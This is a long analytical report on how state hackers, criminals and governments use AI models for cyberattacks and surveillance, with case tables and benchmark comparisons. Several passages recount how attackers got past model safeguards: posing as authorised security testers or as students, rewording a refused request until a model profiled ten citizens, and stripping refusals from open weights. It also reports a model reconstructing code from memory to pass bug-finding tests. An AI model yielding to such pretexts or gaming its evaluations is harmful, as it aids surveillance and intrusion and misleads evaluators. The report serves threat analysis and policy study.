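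The attackers used two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. As in the GTG-1002 case, they got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. When one approach failed, the system sent another agent to search the internet for ideas, according to *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

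Dream's findings led several news outlets to call the attack fully autonomous. Taiwanese officials described a "hybrid approach", according to Liu in the CNN report *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. This suggests that people did more of the work than those outlets reported. Someone also had to assemble the system and choose Taiwan. The evidence supports a high degree of autonomy during the attack but does not rule out human involvement in it.

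The evidence linking the attack to China is weaker than many headlines suggest. The attackers' tool used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in traditional Chinese, which helps to identify the victim. Simplified Chinese is consistent with a mainland operator, but people also use it in Singapore and Malaysia, and it doesn't show whether the operator was a spy or a criminal. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream did not name an actor or group. Taiwan has not confirmed the attackers' origin either.

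### Iran

In the Iranian cases, hackers mostly asked AI models for help. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that an Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, had used OpenAI's models to write phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control devices and their default passwords.

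CyberAv3ngers, the group in the second case, had broken into control devices at American water utilities in late 2023. Those devices had default passwords or none, and OpenAI did not connect the break-ins to ChatGPT. It judged that its models gave the group only limited help, which the group could have got from publicly available tools.

AI can also expose the people who use it. Google reported in November 2025 that MuddyWater, an Iranian espionage group, got help from Gemini by pretending to be students. While asking for help with a script, one of the hackers pasted in the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's activity.

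### North Korea

North Korea's best-documented use of AI is in job fraud. North Korean programmers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the United States often keeps the employer's laptop at home so the worker seems to be logging in from that address. Much of the salary goes to the North Korean government, and some workers have also stolen data and demanded a ransom for it.

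American prosecutors have proved parts of this scheme in court. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. In July a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept laptops for these workers, to eight and a half years in prison.

The evidence on the workers' use of AI comes from companies. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that the workers used AI to put their photographs on stolen identity documents and were trying out voice-changing software. Microsoft had not yet seen them combine fake video and fake voices in interviews. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that some of the workers seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude, yet kept their jobs at large American technology companies. The employers had given the workers access, so AI was not helping anyone break in.

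Google has also seen North Korean hackers use AI for more technical work. APT45, a group associated with the country's military intelligence, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether published attack code worked. Google judged in its May report that this would give the group a larger stock of attacks than it could practically manage without AI. Google did not link the prompts to a particular break-in.

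### The United States

The United States has published more about its plans to use AI in offensive hacking than its rivals have. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the command expects spending to fall to $124 million in 2028 and $50 million in 2029.

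The percentage is large mainly because the starting sum was small. The 2027 request is less than 1 percent of what the Pentagon plans for all its cyber activities, which MeriTalk reports is nearly $20.5 billion. But it is almost five times the $28 million that the White House requested for CAISI. In its budget documents, the command justifies the request partly by citing investment in AI by rivals, "particularly China". Rivalry is thus an argument for spending on AI attacks as well as AI security.

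Cyber Command divides the work into intelligence, offence, defence and shared foundations such as training models. For offence, it wants AI to help find targets, plan missions and automate manual steps, so that its hackers have more options and need less time. The published figures do not show how much of the $138 million would go to offence.

In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, described the military's purpose as being "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He was open to using Chinese open-source models if operators wanted them. Asked about harm to civilians, Novotny discussed training a model "to go hack an entire country" and said the military would know in advance about hospitals and schools. He also said Cyber Command would never release a tool without human oversight.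 *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Ronzelle Green replaced him in September.

The NSA, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was unclear then what the agency was using the model for, and other organisations with access were mostly checking their own systems for flaws. In June the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offence and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

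Later summaries of the Financial Times report differ on whether the NSA was already using Claude Mythos for offensive operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says it was, whereas TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency had begun exploring such use. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

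Contractors are also selling AI for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Forbes reported that Twenty, a start-up in Virginia, had signed a contract with Cyber Command worth up to $12.6 million. The company advertised jobs building AI agents for offensive operations. Booz Allen Hamilton, a much larger contractor, published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks AI models by their hacking ability and urges the government to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". The company would probably benefit if the government took this advice. Bearman's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) also calls for the United States to lead in this field, but argues that government and industry must create safeguards to make that possible.

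No public source appears to have documented a specific American break-in that relied on AI. Companies have described Russian and Chinese operations that used AI, but outsiders know little about those countries' budgets and more about American spending. By the standard this report applies to China, Cyber Command's intention to use AI for offence is established, because the evidence comes from its own officials and documents. The NSA's use of Mythos for offence is credibly reported but not established, because the sources are unnamed.

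### China's accusations against the United States

China regularly accuses the United States of hacking. In 2022, Chinese investigators said the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking computer systems used for the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

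These charges are plausible in general. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese authorities also published a technical account of the malware in the time centre case, which is more than Anthropic published about GTG-1002. But similarity to known NSA tools is imperfect evidence of NSA involvement, because hackers leaked many of those tools in 2016 and 2017 and anyone could have reused them.

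American officials usually neither confirm nor deny such claims, and reply that China is the more persistent attacker. The accusations are mainly about conventional hacking, so even if accurate, they reveal little about how the NSA uses AI. But they show why Chinese officials might see American spending on AI offence as a threat, just as American officials see China's.

### Where the assessments agree

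Companies and governments broadly agree that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI found no especially new attack methods among the state hackers using their models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that hackers were adding AI to "old playbooks". Even in September 2026, after describing far more automated campaigns, Anthropic said none depended on an entirely new technique.

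The Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment, similarly says that AI can magnify the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and it identifies agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend. According to Defense One, the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor.

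The main disagreement is over how independent the agents have become. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a roughly 25 to 35 percent chance. The Taiwan attack may already have disproved this forecast, depending on how much of the work people did and whether the attack counts as advanced.

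Google said in September that it had not seen anyone use AI to find a zero-day and exploit it against a real target without human help. That does not contradict Dream's account of Taiwan, since hackers can also get into a network through weak passwords or known flaws. In November, Google said attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents.

### What the public record leaves out

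As with GTG-1002, Anthropic's records of these cases cover only what the hackers did with Claude. Google has a wider view because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for customers, which can sometimes reveal the use of AI that Google did not supply. In May, for example, Google reported with high confidence that criminals had used a model, probably not Gemini, to develop a zero-day attack.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable ones it found. Google says hackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Readers who see only the case studies will therefore overestimate how advanced the average operation is. Companies have a commercial reason to emphasise autonomous attacks, too. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*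 (2026) uses them to promote a Google security product.

The choice of countries is just as uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so a hacker working for one of those governments breaks the rules by opening an account. But the NSA is an authorised user. Anthropic publishes reports on foreign spies who use Claude, while its own engineers, according to the Financial Times, help the NSA use Mythos. The number of published cases from each country therefore can't be used to judge which government uses AI most.

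The use of open-weight models is even harder to document. A government that runs Qwen or DeepSeek on its own computers leaves no records with an AI company, and investigators may learn about it only if the hackers make a mistake. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who used DeepSeek in an agent and breached three organisations. The case became public because he accidentally exposed his own files. Dream likewise used the attackers' files to learn how the Taiwan attack worked. Careful intelligence services probably make fewer such mistakes, so the known cases may overrepresent careless hackers.

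Government assessments do not always provide independent evidence. GAO credits industry reporting for the two attacks it highlights, so citing both GAO and the original company report would count the same evidence twice. Intelligence agencies may know much more, but they seldom publish the evidence behind their judgements.

### The main cases compared

The table omits GTG-1002. Dates show when the information became public, and "none reported" means the source does not link the use of AI to a successful attack.

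| Actor | Date | Source | Use of AI | Confirmed result | Confidence in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Ran phishing, rebuilt detected malware and sorted stolen data | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records | No level stated; consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
| APT28 (Russia) | July and Nov 2025 | Ukrainian government; Google | Malware asked Qwen to write commands | Used in attacks on Ukraine; losses not public | Moderate, according to Ukraine |
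| GTG-10007 (China) | Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Searched for zero-days, scouted targets and collected public material | Student data and citizen records stolen; access to a retailer's systems | Operators probably in Changsha; state direction not established |
| UNC6508 (China) | Sept 2026 | Google, reported by ITPro | Ran a local model on hijacked cloud computers | Intrusions at American medical facilities | China-linked; no level given |
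| Attackers of Taiwan | Aug 2026 | Dream, reported by Paganini | Up to eight agents scouted and attacked at once | 85 accounts breached; over 2,500 personnel records taken | Suspected Chinese; no group or government named |
| CyberAv3ngers (Iran) | Oct 2024 | OpenAI | Asked about industrial devices and default passwords | None reported | US government links the group to the Revolutionary Guards |
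| APT45 (North Korea) | May 2026 | Google | Analysed known flaws and checked attack code | None reported | Group named; no level given |
| North Korean remote workers | June to Aug 2025 | Justice Department, Microsoft and Anthropic | Altered photographs, wrote code and English | Jobs at more than 100 American companies, not all tied to AI | High for the scheme, which court cases support |
| US Cyber Command | April and May 2026 | Axios; Breaking Defense | Plans to speed up targeting and mission planning | None reported | Official statements and budget documents |
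| NSA (United States) | June 2026 | Financial Times, reported by Tom's Hardware | Reported use of Mythos for offence | None reported | Unnamed sources |

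## How much does AI add to what attackers could already do?

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what they would have achieved without it. Suppose a group can break into 30 of 100 companies by hand, and 45 with a model's help. The uplift is 15 companies. Reports on real attacks only show what the attackers achieved with AI. Investigators can work out what the attackers of Taiwan did with their agents, but they cannot rerun the attack without the agents. Skilled hackers were already breaking into ministries and banks long before language models existed.

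A proper experiment would give the same targets to two groups of equally skilled people and let only one group use a model. The main government and company tests of 2026 instead measured what a model can do by itself. Such a test is a fair guide to how much a model helps novices, who would get almost nowhere without it, but a poor guide to how much it helps experts, who might have succeeded anyway.

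### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks for uplift, meaning what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Its September report gives figures for the speed and scale of attacks by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one breach, the hackers started with a single token, a kind of digital pass, stolen from a developer, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, a French-speaking hacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

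Depth means getting further into a system, or into a harder one. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher had Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

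None of the three examples has a baseline showing what the people involved could have done without AI. The French-speaking hacker searched the apps with TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning tool, and could have done much of that work without AI. Nobody appears to have timed the cloud intruders or the Anthropic researcher doing the same job without a model.

### How far models get in simulated attacks

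The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives models two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a cyber range, it attacks a simulated network from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. AISI found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the ranges. On one range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

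The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A commenter in dgavey's Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, quoted some of the reasons from AISI's paper on its test networks. No security team defended these networks, and the testers had not set the security software to block attacks. Models also lost no points for setting off alarms, though in a real company an alarm at the third step might have ended the attack.

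The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine behind Chrome. It divides the work of building each exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, into 16 steps. One step is to read any part of the program's memory, and the last is to run any code the attacker chooses. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last step and so did not complete an attack.

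### Was Mythos Preview a real jump?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and found a large improvement in exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

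Some sceptics had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored so close to the maximum on several older benchmarks that those tests could no longer measure a difference between them.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Finding unknown flaws is a different skill, and the evidence that models have suddenly improved at it is much weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so defenders were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on that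 budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, could make a fairer comparison because they had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown one, and AISLE sells a competing product. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs without these models.

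Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This still saves time, because a person has to check each report.

The doubts about finding flaws do not apply to Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into small building blocks and join those into a complete attack. That work has traditionally needed rare skills, so a model that does it well could help a mediocre hacker more than one that only finds more bugs.

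### What 832 banned accounts show

Tests measure what models can do, whereas account records show what attackers ask them to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. One account could count in several rows of this table:

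| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software and other defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges and causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare tools, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. This balance shifted slightly during the year. Use of Claude for writing malware and other tools fell by 12 percent and for phishing by 8.6 percent, while use for looking up the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent.

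Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for risk. The share they rated medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations. But the score combines how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share could therefore have risen because the criminals were more threatening or the victims bigger, even if the model helped no more than before. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise.

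The choice of accounts also limits the result. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which probably favours people who did a lot of their work through Claude. It leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most capable attackers may deliberately use open models or other companies' services to avoid being watched. The percentages therefore describe a year of detected misuse at one company, not hackers in general.

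Perhaps the most useful finding is that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. GTG-1002, the espionage group from September 2025, had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one step after another. Defenders who judge attackers by the number or difficulty of their methods could easily miss similar groups.

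### An open-weight model catches up

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) introduced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that happened to be strikingly good at security work. If hacking skill comes with general ability, other developers will reach it too, even without trying to. About five months later, anyone could download a model that built exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview did.

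Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in isolated test systems. Vonk gives the scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in V8 (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Chance alone could produce gaps this small. The more important comparison is with GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored zero on the second test.

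A 12 percent success rate on ExploitBench can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails on a hard flaw once is likely to fail on it again.

The scores also depend on how the testers run the benchmark. In the July test of Kimi K3, the best American models completed exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, an average of fewer than six flaws per run if Anthropic made ten attempts at each. Newer models may account for part of that difference, and the testers may also have allowed different amounts of time or help.

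Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large advance for open models. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular asked it to carry out 13 multistage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the firm's best result yet for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

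GLM-5.3's close match with Mythos Preview depends mostly on Anthropic's two tests, and the gap appears somewhat larger on broader measures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores as high on Epoch AI's hacking index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If Barry counts from early September, by which time GLM-5.3's weights were public, the model matched the best closed models of February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

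Zhipu's own figures also show a gap. The company reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent, against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to the technology news site KrASIA. Zhipu claimed a narrow lead on another benchmark, CyberGym, with 84.5 percent against 83.8 percent. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly exhausted as a test. CyberGym also gives models a description of each flaw, so a high score does not show that a model can find flaws unaided.

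Irregular found another problem with bug-finding tests. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to locate them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which gave it clues to the answer or supported a finding it had already made. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the researchers changed, but this helps much less with a real program whose flaw has been there from the start. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so recalling code may inflate American models' scores too.

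### What a lead of a few months can protect

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On another measure, it performed only as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, depending on the test. AISI sees this lag as time for people with access to closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

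Restricting the best American models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, but it can do little once an open model has that ability. A hospital's risk depends on what attackers can already download, not on how far ahead of that the best American model is. A longer lead helps the hospital only if it further delays attackers from getting the next dangerous ability, and if somebody uses the extra time to fix software.

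Chinese developers can also delay wider release. Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds. Zhipu also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring cover only Zhipu's own service, and according to Vonk, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the trained refusals for about $1,200.

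American policy is weakest on open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones yet.

### Stolen keys

Attackers can also use an American model through someone else's account. A customer's software identifies itself to an AI company with an API key, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer, who is billed for them.

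In several of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the hackers stole their victims' AI keys along with other data. Anthropic reported that they used one key for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity service, continue an attack on a nonprofit and work on a shop for stolen payment cards. In the same report, Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims.

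A stolen API key weakens the controls that depend on knowing the customer. A ban on users in China or Russia does little to stop a thief who uses an American company's account, and the thief's requests may be hard to distinguish from the company's own. But the model's safeguards and the developer's monitoring still apply, so a key is less useful to a careful spy than a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Companies can limit the damage by capping spending on each key and replacing keys regularly.

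### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that look after important software used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. These organisations were Anthropic's partners, which may have made their assessments more favourable, but they also had good reason to notice if the model wasn't useful.

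Finding a flaw protects users only after it has been fixed and they have installed the fix. Firefox's code is public, for example, so an attacker can see a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. The attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong and build an exploit for everyone still running the old version. Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. According to their *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits that cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

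Faster patching is the obvious response, and it was becoming urgent anyway. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Verizon probably collected those figures before Mythos Preview existed, so the model is unlikely to explain the rise.

Supporters of open models think defenders need them as much as attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a hack after American models refused to help, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Restrictions on closed models also hinder defenders. Mishcon de Reya's testers found that the safeguards on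 Claude Fable interrupted routine security work.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a different reason to worry about open models. He argues that no single task, such as building exploits, holds most criminal groups back, and that they could gain more from privately run agents that help with every stage of an attack. If he is right, exploit benchmarks miss much of the uplift, and the thousands of flaws repaired through Project Glasswing would not stop a criminal who logs in with a stolen password.

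So far, there is little public evidence of the disaster some people expected. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and a model running on a criminal's own computer leaves few traces. Attackers have already used other open models in serious crimes, such as a DeepSeek model in the South Korean bank break-ins that the House Homeland Security Committee described.

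The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from one organisation to another. A browser maker with its own security team can use the same models as its attackers and send a fix to most users within days. A small hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody updates. It could be worse off when defenders find and publish flaws, because attackers can now use a model to work out from each published fix how to break into equipment that hasn't been updated.

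## Have foreign adversaries used AI to harm citizens?

Foreign governments have used AI against citizens, but most of the documented targets are their own dissidents, religious minorities and exiles. Criminals and dishonest businesses have used it against ordinary people in South Korea and the United States, with no public evidence so far of a government behind them. There appears to be no public case of a foreign government seriously harming American civilians with AI.

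A speaker who says that adversaries use AI to harm citizens has five things to prove:

1. Ability: the adversary has AI that could do the harm.
2. Attempt: somebody tried to use it that way.
3. Completed act: the attempt worked.
4. Harm to identifiable people: particular people lost money, privacy or freedom, or suffered injury.
5. State responsibility: a government carried out the act, ordered it or paid for it.

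Government involvement and harm to citizens need separate evidence, because a government can be behind an attempt that hurts nobody, and a criminal can rob thousands of people without any government's help.

### Surveillance and repression

The strongest evidence concerns surveillance. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described four operations in which people in China used Claude to watch or profile minorities, believers and critics of the government:

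| Operation | People targeted | Probable operator | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-14010 | Uyghurs in Syria; Uyghur journalists abroad | Contractor for state security | Low |
| GTG-14020 | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian communities | Government-aligned intelligence desk | None given |
| GTG-14021 | Petitioners in China; Hong Kong democrats and Uyghur groups abroad | People linked to city police and state security | None given |
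| GTG-14022 | Dissidents, minorities, Taiwanese politicians, labour and student activists | Contractor with government clients | Medium |

In the first and last cases, Anthropic's confidence levels apply to the judgement that a contractor did the work rather than a government office. Anthropic gives no separate level for the link to the Chinese state, which it infers from the choice of targets, the official templates and vocabulary, and what some users disclosed about themselves. One user, for example, said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

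The Syrian operation came closest to contacting its targets. The operator used other tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude turn them into Chinese-language records. Claude then helped identify people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operator focused particularly on people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghur homeland in western China, where the authorities could pressure those relatives.

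The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered people money to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted the money.

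Spying on foreign soldiers is ordinary espionage, even when the method is unpleasant. The same operator's plans for Uyghur journalists are harder to defend because they included organising mass complaints against the journalists' accounts and using networks of fake accounts to discredit them.

GTG-14021 comes closest to repression inside China. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens for "control". This could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for questioning or monitoring them closely. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

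These were completed acts of surveillance, and the people in the files lost privacy. It is unknown what happened to them next, and Anthropic does not report that police detained any of the ten citizens or disrupted the march.

Chinese security agencies watched all of these groups long before chatbots existed, so the added harm from AI depends on how much more the agencies can now do. Anthropic says that a religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. That would be a large increase in productivity, but there is no published count of the old teams' output.

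The evidence of a government link is stronger for Iran. Anthropic has high confidence that two groups of Claude users were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One group claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but secretly collected users' identities from social networks.

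*AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, says that AI surveillance systems Iran deployed during and after the 2022 protests "likely facilitated" the violent suppression of unrest in January 2026. If this is right, AI has contributed to physical harm on a large scale, though the analysis does not tie any particular victim to an AI system.

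Few of the known targets are American. In one exception, an Iran-linked user had Claude help profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and also sought intelligence on US citizens. Anthropic does not report any attacks on the people profiled.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In autumn 2026, hackers who apparently used AI agents broke into South Korean banks and other financial companies. The breaches came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported an early count of seven institutions and at least 68,000 people affected. By 14 October, regulators had found 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

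The theft clearly harmed identifiable people. The stolen data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use to prove their identity. Some records also showed customers' incomes and borrowing. As of mid-October, regulators had found no evidence that the hackers obtained account or card numbers.

AI probably played a role in the attacks, but this is not fully established. Officials suspected that the attackers used a Chinese security tool called Artex AI, and President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. Ordinary negligence also contributed. Park reports that regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found weaknesses at 130 of them, such as missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. A competent hacker might have breached some of these firms without AI.

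Nobody has shown that a state was responsible for the attacks. Investigators found 33 internet addresses connected with them, and the financial supervisor linked those addresses to at least 12 countries. Investigators had not yet established whether one group was behind all the attacks. CrowdStrike described a Chinese-speaking attacker seeking money. The breaches therefore show how criminals can use a Chinese tool to harm citizens, but they are not evidence of an attack by the Chinese government.

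AI from a friendly country can also put citizens' personal data at risk. In September, Australian officials said OpenAI's agents had hacked the Medicare database, which holds personal data on most Australians. Smalley reports that OpenAI later apologised to Australia's parliament. Better defences at the database would have helped against both those agents and a foreign spy.

### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and an Iranian attack

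American officials often illustrate the Chinese threat with two hacking campaigns, neither of which has a known connection to AI. Volt Typhoon hid inside American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies, spied on politicians and copied many other people's call records. The main government advisories on the campaigns, from February 2024 and August 2025, describe stolen passwords, built-in administrative tools and known flaws in routers, and do not attribute any of the work to AI.

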